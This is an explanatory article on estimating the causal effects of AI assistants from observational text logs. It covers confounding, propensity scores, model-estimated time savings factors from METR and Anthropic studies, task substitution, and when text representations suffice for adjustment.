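# Estimating the causal effects of AI deployments from text logs

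## Why does comparing people who used an AI with people who did not mislead?

Organizations that deploy AI assistants accumulate text such as customer chats, coding sessions, support tickets, clinical notes and other documents. Many want to use this text to learn what effects the AI caused, such as whether it made work faster or customers more satisfied. The standard way to measure such effects is a randomized experiment, in which chance decides who gets the AI, but most organizations have run no experiment on most of the things they want to know. They instead have *observational data*, which are records of people who decided for themselves when to use the AI.

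Researchers have spent decades developing methods for drawing causal conclusions from such data, and some newer methods use text. A language model turns each ticket or chat into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, which an analyst uses to find cases that were alike before the AI was involved. Whether this can work depends on how the cases with AI came to differ from those without it.

### What the logs contain

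Few logs contain all three things an analyst needs: the *treatment* (the thing whose effect is in question, here some form of AI assistance), the *outcome* it may have changed, and enough about the circumstances to judge which cases were comparable.

Customer-support data can record both how agents used an AI and how their chats turned out. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where human agents could see suggestions from an AI assistant. The session logs hold start and end times, the category of the problem, the number of chats the agent had open, any return visit about the same problem and the customer's rating, though customers rated only about 15% of chats. The transcripts hold every message with its sender and time. The data also show whether the agent sent a suggestion unchanged, edited it or did neither. The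 software company studied in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) also tracks how long a support chat takes, whether the agent resolves it, and how a random sample of customers felt afterwards.

Logs of coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands, record much more of what the AI did. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with the developers' prompts, the agent's replies and commands, and a line-by-line record of whether a human or the agent wrote the final code. The logs in *AgentLogs* (2026) also include the agent's reasoning text. Outcomes are harder to infer from these logs. Users kept 65.0% of what the agent produced in sessions where it wrote nearly all the final code, and 55.9% where human and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that this difference could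 mean better output or laxer checking. SWE-chat also includes only sessions from developers who opted in and saved the logging tool's checkpoints, which according to *AgentLogs* biases the sample toward successes. The average session in SWE-chat scored 73.2 out of 100 for success. If 10% of all sessions were abandoned and never logged, and each counted as zero, the true average would be 65.9.

Some logs only count clicks and keystrokes. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of such data from JetBrains code editors, acknowledges that they do not capture what a developer was trying to do. Logs can also misrecord who used the AI and when. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), usage data listed 113 developers as never adopting the AI tools, but 36 of them had submitted at least one AI-made code change. Reclassifying those 36 and correcting the adoption dates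 of 87 others raised the estimated effect of adoption from 0.354 to 0.410 on the study's scale.

Clinical notes, by contrast, describe many of the patient's circumstances in the clinician's own words, but *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (2025) warns that they often lack explicit information about the factors that matter most for a fair comparison. A finished document may also contain no sign of whether its author had help from an AI.

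### A support desk where the AI seems to do harm

Comparing users with non-users could mislead badly even if the log were perfect. For example, an invented support desk receives 1,000 tickets, 600 easy and 400 hard. Without AI, its agents resolve 90% of the easy tickets and 50% of the hard ones. The AI raises both rates by 5 percentage points. Agents use it mostly when they are stuck, so they use it on 120 easy tickets and 300 hard ones.

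| Tickets | With AI | Resolved | Without AI | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (600) | 120 | 114 (95%) | 480 | 432 (90%) |
| Hard (400) | 300 | 165 (55%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All (1,000) | 420 | 279 (66.4%) | 580 | 482 (83.1%) |

The AI raised the resolution rate by 5 percentage points on both easy and hard tickets, but the bottom row shows a rate of 66.4% with AI and 83.1% without. A manager who looks only at that row may well cancel the contract. The row mixes the AI's effect with the choice of when to use it, because hard tickets make up 71% of the AI group and 17% of the other. Comparing easy tickets with easy ones and hard with hard recovers the 5-point gain. More tickets in the same proportions would give the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error.

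The same kind of sorting happens in real workplaces, though its direction varies. On Taobao, the fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings before the assistant arrived used it in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated fifth. A raw comparison of chats would therefore make the assistant look worse than it is. At Microsoft, the bias would make the AI look better. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) found that engineers who had been creating two or more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a week had 34% higher odds of trying a new coding agent than engineers who had been creating none. The busier engineers would have produced more code even without the agent. The study therefore compared adopters' output with a forecast of what they would have produced without it, based on the output of non-adopters,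 and estimated that the agent increased completed pull requests by 24%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that adopters selected themselves and that the estimate may still be biased.

Whether someone uses AI can depend on their personality and the task together. In the survey behind *AI Where It Matters* (2025), being accountable for a task was associated with more AI use, but only among developers who were keen on technology. Developers with more AI experience reported using AI more, while those with more software experience reported using it less. Firms also choose whether to adopt AI, and *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) argues that observational studies cannot reliably separate that choice from the economic shocks around it or from AI's effect on hiring. Because so many factors influence who uses AI, an analyst can seldom guess even whether a raw comparison gives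 too high or too low an estimate of its effect.

### The same problem in symbols

Let $T_i = 1$ if an agent uses the AI on ticket $i$, and $T_i = 0$ otherwise. Each ticket has two *potential outcomes*: $Y_i(1)$, what happens with the AI, and $Y_i(0)$, what happens without it. The effect on that ticket is the difference between them, which nobody ever observes, because each ticket goes only one way. What an analyst can hope for is the *average treatment effect*, the mean difference over a stated population:

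$$\tau = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

For the support desk $\tau$ is 5 points. The raw comparison is a different quantity, and it splits into two parts:

$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E[Y \mid T=0] = E[Y(1)-Y(0) \mid T=1] + \big(E[Y(0) \mid T=1] - E[Y(0) \mid T=0]\big)$$

The first part is the AI's effect on the 420 tickets where agents used it, again 5 points. The part in brackets is the gap that would have existed if nobody had used the AI. Agents would then have resolved 61.4% of those tickets and 83.1% of the others, a gap of −21.7 points. The two parts add up to −16.7 points, the manager's figure.

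Difficulty produces that gap because it is a *confounder*, something that influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome. *Adjustment* means comparing treated and untreated cases that are alike in the confounders, then averaging over the population. With $X$ for the confounders:

$$\tau = \sum_x \big(E[Y \mid T=1, X=x] - E[Y \mid T=0, X=x]\big)\, P(X=x)$$

Here that is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. The weights don't affect the result because the effect is the same on both kinds of ticket. If the AI added 10 points on hard tickets and nothing on easy ones, the correct average effect would be 4 points over all tickets, but 7.1 points over the tickets where agents used the AI.

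We can get the same answer using the *propensity score*, which is the probability that a case gets the treatment, given what an observer could know about it beforehand: $e(x) = P(T=1 \mid X=x)$. It is 120/600 = 0.20 for easy tickets and 300/400 = 0.75 for hard ones. Dividing each count of resolved tickets by the probability that such a ticket landed in its group corrects for the uneven sorting. This gives 114/0.20 + 165/0.75 = 790 resolved tickets out of 1,000 with AI and 432/0.80 + 50/0.25 = 740 without it, which is again a difference of 5 points. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that adjusting for this single number is enough to remove the bias from all the observed characteristics that go into it, however many there are. This is useful when the characteristics come from a page of text, but it does not correct for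 confounders that nobody recorded.

### When the formula gives the right answer

We can always calculate the difference in outcomes between people who used an AI and people who did not, but that difference is the effect of the AI only if several conditions hold. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) treats three of them as the conditions for learning effects from observational data.

One assumption is that there is *no unmeasured confounding*. Among tickets with the same $X$, agents' use of the AI must be unrelated to how the tickets would have turned out with or without it. In symbols, $(Y(0), Y(1)) \perp T \mid X$. A randomized experiment satisfies this automatically, as a course handout from UC Davis notes, but observational data cannot confirm it. How to interpret a result can depend on whether this assumption holds. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) followed 148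 students in a mathematics course between two midterm exams and found that each additional 100 messages to an AI tutor was associated with a score about 3 points lower on the second exam. The analysis already adjusted for the earlier exam, students' confidence in their own ability and their use of a homework-feedback tool. The tutor may have done students' thinking for them. Or students who fell behind after the first exam may have asked for more help, which the adjustment could not have accounted for.

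*Overlap* requires that every kind of case has some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of not getting it, so $0 < e(x) < 1$ for every $x$ in the population. If the support desk's agents had used the AI on all 400 hard tickets, the log would have no hard tickets handled without it, and the formula would include an average over an empty group. An analyst could restrict the question to easy tickets, or guess how the hard ones would have fared without the AI, but could not compare hard tickets handled with and without it.

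*Consistency* requires the treatment to be one definite thing, so that the outcome logged for an AI-assisted case is the $Y(1)$ of the definition. This is hard to satisfy in AI deployments. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted fifteen model versions in one release of SWE-chat. On Taobao, agents with access sent an AI suggestion unchanged in 17.1% of chats and an edited one in 4.4%, and "used the AI" covers both. The untreated condition can be just as unclear. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) estimated the effect of adopting the coding tool Cursor on open-source projects, but the comparison projects may have been using other AI tools. The paper therefore interprets its result as the effect of Cursor compared with current practice, not with working without AI.

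*Introduction to Causal Inference* (Neal, 2020) adds to these *no interference*, or no spillover: one case's treatment must not change another case's outcome. At Microsoft, engineers described using the coding agents to write documentation and build tools for their whole team. A colleague who never opened the agent may have gained from that, in which case comparing the two engineers understates the benefit. Spillover also depends on the unit of analysis. Ni and colleagues report that Taobao's human agents work independently of one another, so spillover between agents should be small. But each agent handles several chats at once, and among the highest-rated agents, AI use lengthened the time spent away from the chat at hand by an estimated 26.9%, though this estimate is rather imprecise. An analyst who treated those chats as separate cases would miss how AI help in one chat affected the next.

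### Access, use, model, feature

"The effect of the AI" can mean at least four things, and they call for different comparisons.

A company deciding whether to buy licenses needs to know the effect of *access*. That means comparing people who could use the AI with similar people who could not, regardless of whether those with access used it. Alibaba randomly gave its assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 agents, and access raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. A gradual rollout also allows this comparison if the groups that get the tool later are comparable to those that get it first. In the published version of the support-desk study (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which used such a rollout among 5,172 agents, access raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%.

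The effect of access to an AI depends on how often people use it. Estimating the effect of *using the AI on a task* requires comparing the same kind of task with and without it, as in the invented support desk. This comparison is confounded even within a randomized experiment, because agents were given the assistant by lottery but chose when to use it. Ni and colleagues dealt with this by scaling up the effect of access. In the ratings data, access raised the share of chats with AI use by 22.8 percentage points and the rating by 0.042 points. They attributed the whole gain to the additional use, so going from no use to use in every chat would raise the rating by 0.042/0.228 = 0.184 points. This assumes that access mattered only through use, and the result applies to agents whose use rose because they had access. An ordinary log has no lottery, so its analyst has to rely on adjustment.

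For *one model instead of another*, the comparison is between requests that could have gone to either. Companies often employ a router, software that picks a model for each request. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, explain that if the router sends harder requests to the larger model, the logs can make the larger model look worse. They leave open whether the prompt and the rest of the logged context are enough to adjust for this. When people choose the tool, the problem is at least as bad. In the Microsoft study, weeks with any use of GitHub's Copilot CLI went with 24.9% more completed pull requests, and weeks with any use of Anthropic's Claude Code with 11.4% more. Each figure compares engineers with their own weeks without the tool. But different engineers used the two tools, and Claude Code had gone to particular divisions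 and individuals, so the gap between the figures need not be a difference between the products. (The authors disclose that they work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

Last, a developer may want to know the effect of *one feature of the AI's replies*, such as their length or their readiness to agree with the user. Estimating that effect requires comparing the same AI with the feature switched on and off. *Tailored to you* (2026), on personalized chatbots, estimated separate effects for a memory condition and a survey condition, and its preregistered results held up when it accounted for participants' use of other chatbots. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also asked participants whether they wanted to discuss the current task with the AI or save the conversation for a later task, and found no evidence that people seek AI advice on the tasks where it has an unusual effect. In ordinary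 logs, the user's message shapes the reply, so a long answer may just reflect a hard question. The conversation then contains both the treatment and the confounders, a problem that *The Confounder Trap* (2026) examines for documents in general.

### Reading the difficulty from the text

The support desk comparison was easy to correct because the log had a column for difficulty. Real logs seldom have one, but they do have the customer's message, and a message about a forgotten password differs from one about an export that still fails for some users after two fixes. If the agent read that message before deciding to use the AI, a language model may be able to detect in it whatever prompted the decision. An analyst could then replace $X$ with a representation of the text and adjust for that, although text can be an imperfect measure of difficulty.

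Researchers were using text to remove confounding before today's AI assistants existed. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gathers a dozen such studies, most of them on social media and none on the effects of an AI assistant. Its running example is the effect of smoking on life expectancy. Occupation may influence both, and a researcher without occupation records might infer people's occupations from their social media posts, using the text as a surrogate for the missing variable. In other cases the language itself is the confounder. For example, the topic of an academic article can affect both how readers perceive the author's gender and how many citations the article receives.

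One of the studies, by Kiciman and colleagues in 2018, used the Twitter accounts of more than 63,000 college students to estimate how drinking affects their success. The researchers had no demographic data, so they compared students whose earlier posts, reduced to word counts, made them about equally likely to mention alcohol later. They used only earlier posts because adjustment must not use anything that the treatment could have changed. They also had to assume that the posts captured every confounder. Keith and colleagues contrast this with naming the confounders in advance and training a classifier to detect each one. An analyst can check such a classifier against human judgment, but this approach will miss any confounder that nobody thought to name.

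They advised against adjusting for all available text without human checks, because nobody could then diagnose the errors. Language models have since made such unchecked adjustment far easier. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) still lists the high dimensionality of text and the opacity of its representations among the main obstacles. It represents each text as a small set of active features, which are meant to be interpretable, and adjusts only for a subset associated with the treatment.

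## Can transcripts that all involve an AI show how much it helped?

The invented support desk had 580 tickets that agents handled without AI. A company that sells a chatbot usually has no such cases, because its logs contain only conversations with the chatbot. In the notation above, $T = 1$ for every case, so the propensity score is 1 for every $x$ and overlap fails everywhere.

Some researchers fill the gap with a language model's opinion. They give a model the transcript of a task and ask how long a person would have needed to do the same task without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the task took with AI gives a *time savings factor*:

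$$F = \frac{\sum_i \hat{Y}_i(0)}{\sum_i Y_i(1)}$$

Here $Y_i(1)$ is the time task $i$ took with the AI and $\hat{Y}_i(0)$ is the model's estimate of the time without it. A task that took one hour and would otherwise have taken five has a factor of 5, or a time saving of 80%.

This method compares each task with itself, so the result isn't biased even if people who use AI have harder tasks than people who don't. But it depends on the model's judgment. If the model's estimates of how long tasks would take without AI are all 50% too high, the factor will also be 50% too high. Adjusting for the task's difficulty or the user's experience can't correct this, because the log has no untreated cases. Even perfect estimates would show only the effect on tasks that people chose to do with AI.

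### Asking a model for the missing time

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied the idea to 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Claude read each transcript and estimated both parts of the factor. The first was how many hours a competent professional would need for the task, given the right skills, background information and tools. The second was how many minutes the user had spent, including time to read, think and type, and any directly relevant work outside the chat, such as running code. The researchers then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US catalogue of what each occupation involves, and took the median estimate for each task.

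By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. The reduction was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports. Some users finished curriculum-development work in 11 minutes that Claude estimated would have taken 4.5 hours.

In February 2026, Amy Deng of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a smaller study that replaced some of the guesswork with measurement. It used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff had generated in January.

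Deng used the logs to estimate how long each person worked with AI. She divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. Messages at 10:02, 10:07 and 10:31 would therefore count as 20 minutes of work. If a person was active in several sessions during the same window, Deng counted that window once. Her count leaves out windows in which someone read the agent's output without typing.

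A model still estimated the time the work would have taken without AI. Because the transcripts were long, GPT-4o first summarized what the agent had done, leaving the code changes intact. GPT-5 then read the shortened transcript, separated successful requests from failed ones, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful output. Deng told it to give no credit for work that the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for explaining code that the agent had just written. Time people spent on failed attempts still counted as time with AI, so failures lowered the factor.

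Finally, Deng divided the estimated hours by the hours of activity for each person and day, and resampled the days to see how much the result varied. The seven people's factors ranged from 2.1 to 11.6, or from about 1.5 to 13 with the margins of error. The person with the highest factor ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Deng suspects that running agents in parallel raised the factor, but she cannot establish this from her data.

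### How accurate are the estimates?

Anthropic first checked whether Claude's estimates depended on the wording of the question. Its researchers asked about an "employee with appropriate skills" in one version and a "skilled professional" in another, and tried each version on 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. *AgentTime* (2026) found that replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the estimates of two newer models, Fable and Sol, by only about 3%.

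Consistent estimates can still be wrong, so Anthropic also compared Claude's estimates with the times developers had recorded for 1,000 software tasks in JIRA, a project management tool. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, accounting for about 21% of the variation. The developers' own estimates had a correlation of 0.67, accounting for about 45%. Claude was at a disadvantage because it had only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, and overestimates were more common overall. The test did not cover Claude's other estimate, the time users spent with the AI.

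Even a high correlation would not have shown that the time savings factor was accurate. If a model doubled all its estimates, the correlation would stay the same but the factor would double. Epoch AI, a research organization, asked three leading models how long the same pull requests would have taken without AI. The models ranked the pull requests almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but for the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An analyst could therefore get a factor of 2 with one model and 5 with another from the same log.

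Deng checked GPT-5's time estimates against 34 by METR staff. Four people estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one person judged eight more from the resulting pull requests and issues. The correlation was 0.83, and the model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human ones. The human estimates were also guesses, since nobody had timed these tasks without AI, so the check could show only that the model and the staff roughly agreed. Deng considers the results good enough to tell a factor of 1 from 10 or 100, but not to give a precise figure for any individual. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial spreadsheets, tried AI estimates of human working time, judged them too unreliable and used human estimates instead.

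### Why the factor is probably too high

Deng calls her factors a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive the AI made people. Most of the known errors raise these factors, and simple arithmetic shows how much each error could change them.

One reason the estimate may be too high is that the engineer in the question may be slower than the person who did the work. METR's staff tend to specialize, and a specialist needs less time than a generic experienced engineer. If the generic engineer would need 10 hours, the specialist 6, and the specialist with AI 2, the estimated speedup will be a factor of 5 when the true one is 3. GPT-5 did give a longer time than the human in most of the 34 checks. Deng also asked several staff members at the end of a day how much faster Claude Code had made their work, and every answer was below the factor calculated from the transcripts. Even those answers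 may be too high, since developers in an earlier METR experiment overestimated how much AI had helped them.

GPT-5 also processed each transcript separately. Suppose a user quietly gives up on a four-hour task in one session and completes it in another. The model tends to count a task as successful unless the user objects, so it may count eight hours of work instead of four.

Work outside the log is a bigger problem for Anthropic's study, because chatbot users often take the answer elsewhere. Claude could only guess how long they then spent checking or correcting it. Suppose a task would take 90 minutes without AI and takes 18 minutes in the chat, a saving of 80%. If the user spends another 30 minutes fixing the result, the total is 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. Anthropic acknowledges that randomized experiments have typically found smaller savings than it estimated, ranging from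 56% to less than zero. It suggests that unlogged work and the experiments' older AI models may partly explain the difference. In 2026, Anthropic started surveying users about Claude's impact outside their sessions, which it previously couldn't see (Anthropic, 2026).

The log also leaves out tasks for which people did not use AI, which are likely to be the ones where it would have helped least. Imagine ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. The AI can do four of them in 12 minutes each and is useless for the other six. If people use it only for those four, the log will show a speedup of 5 times. But the ten tasks together take 6.8 hours instead of 10, a speedup of only about 1.5 times.

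Deng gives a similar example for a whole working day. A researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where the factor is 1. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 20/8 = 2.5.

The upper bound is "soft" because unlogged work can also raise the overall factor. If the same researcher used a chatbot for two hours of other work and gained far more from it than from AI help with coding, the overall factor could exceed the one for coding. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the people in her study.

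### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The figure of 2.5 still depends on all 20 hours of work being worth doing, but people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Deng had information on eight pull requests for one METR staff member, who would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

A share that large could change the result a lot. Suppose someone works with an AI for 8 hours and the model estimates that the output would have taken 40 hours without it, a factor of 5. If 47% of those 40 hours went to work of no value, the useful part would be 21.2 hours and the factor 2.7. If that work was instead worth half as much per hour as the rest, the factor would be 3.8.

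METR's researchers call work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks". The single transcript with the highest factor Deng found, 196, may be an example. The user typed two messages asking the agent to evaluate 23 software tools, and GPT-5 estimated the job would have taken 785 minutes by hand. Someone without AI might have tried three of the tools and picked one.

In a note on this *task substitution*, METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people did before they had AI from the speedup on the tasks they do now. Let $t_j^0$ and $t_j^1$ be the time that one task of type $j$ takes without and with AI, and let $x_j^0$ and $x_j^1$ be the number of such tasks a person does before and after getting it. METR defines the two speedups as:

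$$\text{old tasks: } \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^0}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^0} \qquad\qquad \text{new tasks: } \frac{\sum_j t_j^0 x_j^1}{\sum_j t_j^1 x_j^1}$$

Transcripts contain the tasks people do now, so they can only be used to estimate the speedup on those tasks, not on the tasks people did before AI. METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of a person's work lies between the two speedups. The speedup on old tasks underestimates the gain because it ignores the benefit of shifting time toward work that AI has made faster. The speedup on new tasks overestimates it because they include work that wouldn't have been worth the time without AI. The result requires people to know how much AI speeds up each task and to divide their time so as to produce the most value. If they don't, METR warns, the old-task speedup could even be the overestimate and the new-task speedup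 the underestimate.

The gap is small when AI is a little faster than people and grows as AI gets faster. The table shows this for someone who, both before and after getting the AI, spends half the day on work that AI speeds up and half on work that it doesn't. Following an example from METR, it measures value as the square root of the product of the amounts of the two kinds of work. The rows for 2 and 5 reproduce METR's examples, and the row for 4 matches Deng's researcher.

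| Speedup on half the work | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 20 times | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.50 |

The speedup on old tasks cannot reach 2 here because half of the old work takes as long as before, but the speedup on new tasks has no such limit.

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares the problem to an invention that turns lead into gold. If gold became almost free, people would buy many things made of it, and valuing those things at the old price of gold would make the buyers seem enormously rich. Similarly, if a literature review takes five minutes with ChatGPT instead of eight hours by hand, counting it as an extra day of work overstates the benefit, because few people would have given up a day for it.

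Cunningham also shows that the estimated gain depends on whether the share of time spent on the tasks is measured before or after AI. Suppose AI makes some tasks five times faster, and people can fairly easily substitute those tasks for other work (an elasticity of substitution of 2). If the tasks took up 10% of working time before AI, total output rises by 40%. If they take up 10% after AI, output rises by only 8.7%. A log of AI use can show only the share after AI, so an analyst who treated it as the share before AI would overstate the gain more than fourfold in this example.

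The same issue affects Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy. Its researchers extrapolated from the 80% saving to estimate that current AI could raise US labor productivity by 1.8% a year for a decade if its use became universal. METR objects that this applies the saving in Claude conversations to all the work in the same O*NET category. Translating one paragraph five times faster doesn't make a translator's whole job five times faster. In a later report, Anthropic (2026) discounted the savings by the share of tasks at which Claude judged itself successful. The estimate fell to 1.2 percentage points a year using chats and 1.0 using requests from other companies' software. This correction accounts for failed tasks but doesn't address METR's objection.

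### When a day holds more than 24 hours of work

Task substitution is especially clear in Epoch AI's study, which applied Deng's approach to finished code. It covered 7,524 pull requests that developers merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. For each one, Epoch AI took the median of the three models' estimates of how long an engineer would have needed without AI. It then added up these estimates by day for each of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the daily totals exceeded 24 hours, compared with 2.0% a year earlier, although the earlier figure comes from only 101 daily totals.

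In Deng's study, the person with the highest factor was active for an average of 11.3 hours a day. Multiplying by that factor, 11.6, gives roughly 130 hours of estimated work per day, more than any engineer could have done without AI. Such totals measure what the person and the AI produced together. They are a poor measure of the hours the AI saved, because without the AI the person would have produced something smaller. Epoch AI therefore treats its own figures as an upper bound on the time saved.

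Its data also do not record how long the contributors worked, so they cannot be used to calculate a time savings factor. Part of the increase may come from wordier code. The models estimated the time needed to reproduce each change exactly, so if AI uses more lines than a person would for the same function, the estimate will probably be higher.

Kwa (2026), by Thomas Kwa of METR, tries to estimate the value of a large increase in output. It starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's job and AI did not speed up the other half, the same square-root formula gives a gain of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. The gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps less with the most important code. If AI-written code is also 1.83 times as long for the same function, which Kwa calls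 a sketchy estimate, the gain is about 2. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Workers report that AI increases their speed more than the value of their work. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways about the value of their work, and the median answers were that AI made it between 1.4 and 2 times as high. These are opinions too, and METR suspects that some of the highest ones are exaggerated.

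### What a proper test would involve

Deng lists a comparison with a randomized experiment as a next step, but nobody appears to have published one by early December 2026. It would be fairly simple to design. Chance would decide which tasks people do with AI, and a model would read the transcripts of those tasks and estimate how long they would have taken without it. Because the two groups of tasks would be alike on average, the model's estimates for one should match the times people actually needed for the other:

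$$E[\hat{Y}(0) \mid T=1] = E[Y \mid T=0]$$

If the model's average estimate was 50% too high, an analyst could correct for that in other logs of similar work. But the experiment would not show how much the work was worth. In a recent METR experiment, some developers said they attempted different kinds of tasks now that they had agents, so METR (2026) cautions that the time differences it measured may not be differences in value.

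Some uses of the estimates need less accuracy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used the estimated human time only to group its agents' tasks by difficulty. It found that success rates generally rose between January and July within several groups. If the estimates were all too high by the same proportion, some tasks would be in the wrong group, but that error alone would not make success rates appear to rise.

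## What must a text contain before adjusting for it removes confounding?

When a log contains cases both with and without AI, an analyst can compare cases whose texts were alike. At the invented support desk, where agents used the AI mostly on hard tickets, that would mean comparing tickets whose messages suggest the same difficulty. This removes confounding only if the text records everything that influenced both the use of the AI and the outcome, and the representation of the text keeps that information.

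Veitch, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, assume separately that a document's words capture the confounding and that the model's representation of the document keeps the relevant part. They take the first assumption as given. They argue that a good language model will satisfy the second, because people react to features such as topic, writing quality and sentiment, and a model needs the same features to process language well. That argument applies only to the representation, since a better model may keep more of a text but can't recover information missing from it.

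Logs omit many of the reasons people use AI at work. A tired support agent may rely on the AI more and resolve fewer tickets, but the customer wrote the message before any agent opened it, so it contains no sign of the agent's fatigue. A manager may press a team in a meeting to use the AI and to close tickets faster, which raises both. A doctor may consult an AI because a patient seems worse than the test results suggest, then write down only the test results. In each example, two cases with identical text can differ in the confounder, and no model can detect that difference from the text.

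In symbols, let $W$ be the text, together with any other columns the analyst adjusts for. The text records enough if

$$(Y(0), Y(1)) \perp T \mid W$$

This is the earlier no-unmeasured-confounding condition, with $W$ in place of $X$. The other columns can help. For example, shift times may partly reflect fatigue, and the date of the manager's meeting may partly reflect the pressure on the team.

### Texts that prompted the decision

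The condition is easiest to defend when whoever chose the treatment did so from the text alone. Suppose a ticket looks like a routine login problem but is really caused by a rare database fault. An agent who had only the ticket could not have known about the fault when deciding whether to use the AI, so such faults will be about as common among similar tickets handled with AI as among those handled without it. They make the outcomes noisier but do not bias the comparison.

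Now suppose the agent also spoke to the customer by phone, and the log contains only the customer's email. The agent may have learned about the fault on the phone and turned to the AI because of it. The email still gives some indication of how hard the problem was, but the fault is now a confounder that the analyst can't observe. In Keith and colleagues' terms, the email is only a surrogate for the confounder.

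Bail decisions in Utah come unusually close to the first situation. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, studied 9,855 cases from four counties in which judges made the first decision about release from files alone, with no hearing and no statement from the defendant or the lawyers. The judge saw the charges, the arresting officer's description of the circumstances in a paragraph or two, the results of any criminal history search the judge chose to run and, for a randomly selected group of defendants, a risk score. The researchers obtained the same materials and adjusted for the officers' descriptions using a language model's representation of them. Because they could see everything the judges saw, they consider it plausible that no unmeasured confounding remained.

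A tired judge may well set bail more often, but the judge's tiredness is not a confounder because it affects whether the defendant commits another crime only through the bail decision. A support agent's tiredness is a confounder because the agent who decides whether to use the AI also handles the ticket. Even a complete record of what agents read is therefore weaker evidence than a complete record of what judges read in Utah.

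An analyst also has to know when the decision happened. If an agent turns to the AI ten minutes into a chat, adjusting only for the customer's opening message leaves out whatever the agent learned in between. This is simpler for software that routes requests between models. If the router bases its choice only on the prompt, and the log holds the whole prompt, the log contains everything that could have influenced the choice. But if the router always sends the same kind of prompt to the same model, there is no overlap, so the models can't be compared on similar prompts.

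### Three grades of sufficiency

Even if the text records the confounding, a representation $Z = \varphi(W)$ will discard some of the text's information. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) uses three conditions for how much $Z$ must keep, which come from *Efficient adjustment for complex covariates* (Christgau and Hansen, 2024). The table lists them from weakest to strongest. The first two must hold for both $t = 1$ and $t = 0$.

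| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | $E[E[Y \mid T=t, Z]] = E[E[Y \mid T=t, W]]$ | Adjusting for the representation gives the same overall average as adjusting for the text |
| Outcome-mean sufficient | $E[Y \mid T=t, Z] = E[Y \mid T=t, W]$ | The representation predicts the average outcome of each kind of case as well as the text does |
| Outcome-distribution sufficient | $Y \perp W \mid T, Z$ | Given the treatment and the representation, the text contains no further information about the outcome |

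Each condition implies the ones above it. A representation can be valid without being outcome-mean sufficient. Suppose some customers have an old version of the software, and agents resolve fewer of their tickets but are just as likely to use the AI on them as on other customers' tickets. A representation that leaves out the version will predict too high a resolution rate for these customers and too low a rate for the others. But tickets of the same difficulty have the same mix of versions with and without AI, so the errors cancel in the average effect.

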